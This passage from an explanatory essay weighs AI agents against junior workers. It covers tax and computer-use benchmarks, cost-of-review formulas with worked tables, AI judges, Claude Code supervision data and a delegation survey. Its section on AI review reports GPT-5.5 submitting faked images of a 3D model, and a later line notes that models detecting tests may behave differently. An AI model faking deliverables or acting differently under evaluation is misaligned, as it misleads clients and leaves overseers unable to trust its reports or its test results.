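Tax work has similar gaps. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) is a test with 50 realistic sets of tax records. In one, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for excluding up to $250,000 of gain from tax. But owners normally must have lived in a home for two of the five years before the sale, so Anna would lose her eligibility around the end of August 2027. The agent didn't mention this deadline, an omission that could cost her money if the sale fell through and she had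 to find another buyer.

The agent answered Anna's question correctly, so it would have received full marks on a test that graded only that answer. A good junior accountant might have answered more slowly but added the warning, though it is unknown whether most juniors would have.

AI agents have been particularly uneven at operating computers. In February 2026 Epoch AI noted that METR's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to work from what appears on the screen. A five-hour horizon on other tasks would correspond to 3 to 7.5 minutes on these. Agents have since improved, at least in games. Mantell and Stewart reported that by October GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the strategy game Slay the Spire at the easiest setting, although leading models had struggled to beat the game six months earlier. At the hardest setting it won 17%, compared with an estimated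 85% for the best human players.

Tests can also give conflicting results for the same occupation. Latent Space tried GPT-6 Astra on practical work and called it one of the first models that were "fully capable AI Engineers". *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 206 tasks from 11 fields. The model ranked first overall but was weak at software engineering. The models and tasks differ, but an employer's hiring decision could depend on which result they read.

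Public test questions may inflate some models' scores more than others'. Mercor added 100 newly written questions to BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information on the internet. The five models Mercor lists scored between 83.3% and 89.4% on the original test. On the extended version they scored between 47.2% and 73.0%, and the model with the highest original score fell to second. The new questions may be harder, or the models may have seen some of the public ones in training. Either way, an employer choosing between agents would learn more from a few dozen of its own unpublished tasks than from small differences on a public leaderboard.

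There is little public evidence for many jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 AI benchmarks with the official list of American occupations. Only 208 of the 923 occupations had at least one task with five or more benchmark questions. These included 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. The benchmarks covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks that make up all 923 occupations, or about 5%.

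### Trying the AI first

An employer may not need an agent that matches anyone. In GDPval's calculation, where an expert reviews the AI's attempt and redoes any failure, the expected time per task is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the time the attempt takes, *R* is the time a person needs to review it, *w* is the chance that the work is good enough and *H* is the time the person needs to do the task alone. Trying the AI saves time if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*) / *H*. If the person can do other work while the agent runs, *M* costs them almost nothing.

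Suppose a report takes an expert 6 hours, or 360 minutes. An agent's report is good enough 40% of the time and a junior's is good enough 70% of the time, so the agent is below the junior threshold. The table shows how much of the expert's time each arrangement uses.

| Who writes the first version | Review time | Expert's expected time | Compared with the expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 45 minutes | 261 minutes | Saves 99 minutes |
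| Agent | 150 minutes | 366 minutes | Loses 6 minutes |
| Junior | 45 minutes | 153 minutes | Saves 207 minutes |
| Junior | 150 minutes | 258 minutes | Saves 102 minutes |

When review takes 45 minutes, the agent saves more than a quarter of the expert's time even though most of its reports fail. The slower review eliminates that saving, although the agent's accuracy is the same. The agent would then have to succeed in more than 41.7% of cases to be worth trying, up from 12.5%.

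The junior saves the expert more time, but the firm also pays the junior. If the junior needs 8 hours and costs half as much per hour as the expert, the junior's time costs as much as 240 minutes of the expert's. With a quick review, the total is equivalent to 393 expert minutes, more than if the expert had done the whole report. The firm might still use the junior, because juniors learn by writing reports, but the less accurate agent is cheaper for this task.

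Running the agent also costs money. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per benchmark task. If an expert costs $54 an hour, roughly the average in GDPval, $26.54 pays for about 30 minutes of the expert's time. Adding those minutes to the quick-review case raises the total from 261 to 291 minutes, which is still less than 360.

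For a short task, the same charge could determine whether an agent is worth trying. Suppose an expert needs an hour to do the task and 10 minutes to review the agent's work. A free agent is worth trying if it succeeds more than 17% of the time, but an agent whose charge equals 30 minutes of the expert's pay has to succeed more than 67% of the time. A short task would probably cost less to run than the benchmark average, so this example overstates the problem. Even so, Kan and colleagues argue that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

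A manager might ask the agent to try again after a failure. If the second attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, the expected time in the quick-review case falls from 261 to about 202 minutes. But if the agent fails for a lasting reason, such as being unable to use the necessary software, the second attempt fails too and the expected time rises to 288 minutes. The manager can find out which kind of failure is more common by recording how often second attempts succeed.

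Epoch's percentages are not suitable values for *w*, because a report that meets 65% of the requirements isn't good enough. If every report needs work, *w* is zero. An expert who reviewed each report for 45 minutes and then rewrote it completely would spend 405 minutes, 45 more than without the agent. If the expert could fix each report in 2 hours instead, the total would be 165 minutes. Ho's attempt to get an article written shows that a draft that looks mostly right may not be quick to fix.

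None of these figures includes the cost of errors that the reviewer misses, which the expected-cost rule for reviewed work adds.

### Why another AI can't yet do the checking

Using AI for the review too would remove much of the remaining cost. The Center for AI Safety tested AI review on the Remote Labor Index by calibrating automated judges on older models and using them to grade newer ones. According to 新智元, the judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times.

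If a judge passes almost three times as many projects as it should, close to two-thirds of the projects it passes are unacceptable, even if it never rejects a good one. A company that relied on this judge would send those unacceptable projects to clients.

In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model. Only someone who opened the model and inspected its shape could discover this. Judging the work took much the same skill with professional software as doing it, so the AI judge had trouble in the same places as the AI worker. Epoch's November tests suggest a related weakness, because the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

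AI criticism can still improve a draft before a person sees it. In the July round of the index, a second agent acted as a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending them back for changes until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety credited this arrangement with turning extra spending into better work. An agent's criticism can apparently be useful even if the agent can't reliably judge when the work is finished.

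### How people supervise agents in practice

The calculation treats review as a single check at the end, but users can also step in while an agent is working. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), using records from Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with long experience did so in more than 40%.

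Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching the work and intervening when something looked wrong, much as a senior gradually gives a trainee more independence. They may also have become complacent, since we can't tell from the records whether they interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes nobody noticed. People who kept using the tool may also have been better at supervising it from the start.

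On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. But as with Utah's prescribing AI, that count gives little information about the cases in which the agent should have asked and didn't. Models that detect they are being tested may also behave differently in ordinary use.

In late 2025, the freelance marketplace Upwork tested how much human feedback helps AI agents. It gave agents more than 300 simple, fixed-price jobs that clients had posted, and had experienced freelancers comment on the results. The agents often failed alone, but feedback raised their completion rates by up to 70% in relative terms. An increase of that size would take an agent from completing 30% of jobs to completing 51%. Each round of feedback took the freelancer about 20 minutes on average.

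At those rates, one round of feedback would save 21% of the time a person needs to do the job, so it would be worthwhile for jobs that take longer than about 95 minutes. Upwork chose jobs that agents had a reasonable chance of completing, and it earns money when clients hire people, so it has an interest in finding that agents need human partners. Feedback doesn't always rescue the work, either. Ho made forty comments on an article that still needed rewriting. The agents in Upwork's study are now old, and newer ones may complete many of the same jobs without help.

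The result complicates using a junior's performance as the threshold, because an agent can be worse than a junior on a first attempt and better after 20 minutes of comments, or the reverse. An employer who plans to supervise the agent should compare it with a junior who receives the same amount of help.

### What people want to hand over

People consider more than performance when deciding what to delegate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each participant considered nine of 45 situations, one from each of nine areas of life. They rated how much of the task they would automate and how much they trusted an AI agent, a human worker or a team of both, and said what they would pay.

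Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. Privacy concerns varied widely by area but did not predict respondents' preferences once the researchers accounted for other factors.

In their written answers, many respondents wanted the agent to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or kept the final say. Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Shao and colleagues, covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers had similar views. They most often preferred an equal partnership with an agent, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

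Such caution may be sensible, because a person who stays involved might catch an error. But that person can also make the result worse. When doctors edited the Google AI's diagnoses, they more often made them worse than better. The survey measured what people wanted after reading a description, so it can't show whether their preferred arrangements would work well or whether they would keep checking the AI's work after months of good results.

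Respondents also wanted less automation when they feared it would make an activity less fulfilling. A more accurate agent wouldn't remove this objection. An employee who enjoys writing to customers may want to keep doing it even if an agent writes better letters, and the employer would have to weigh that preference against the quality of the letters.
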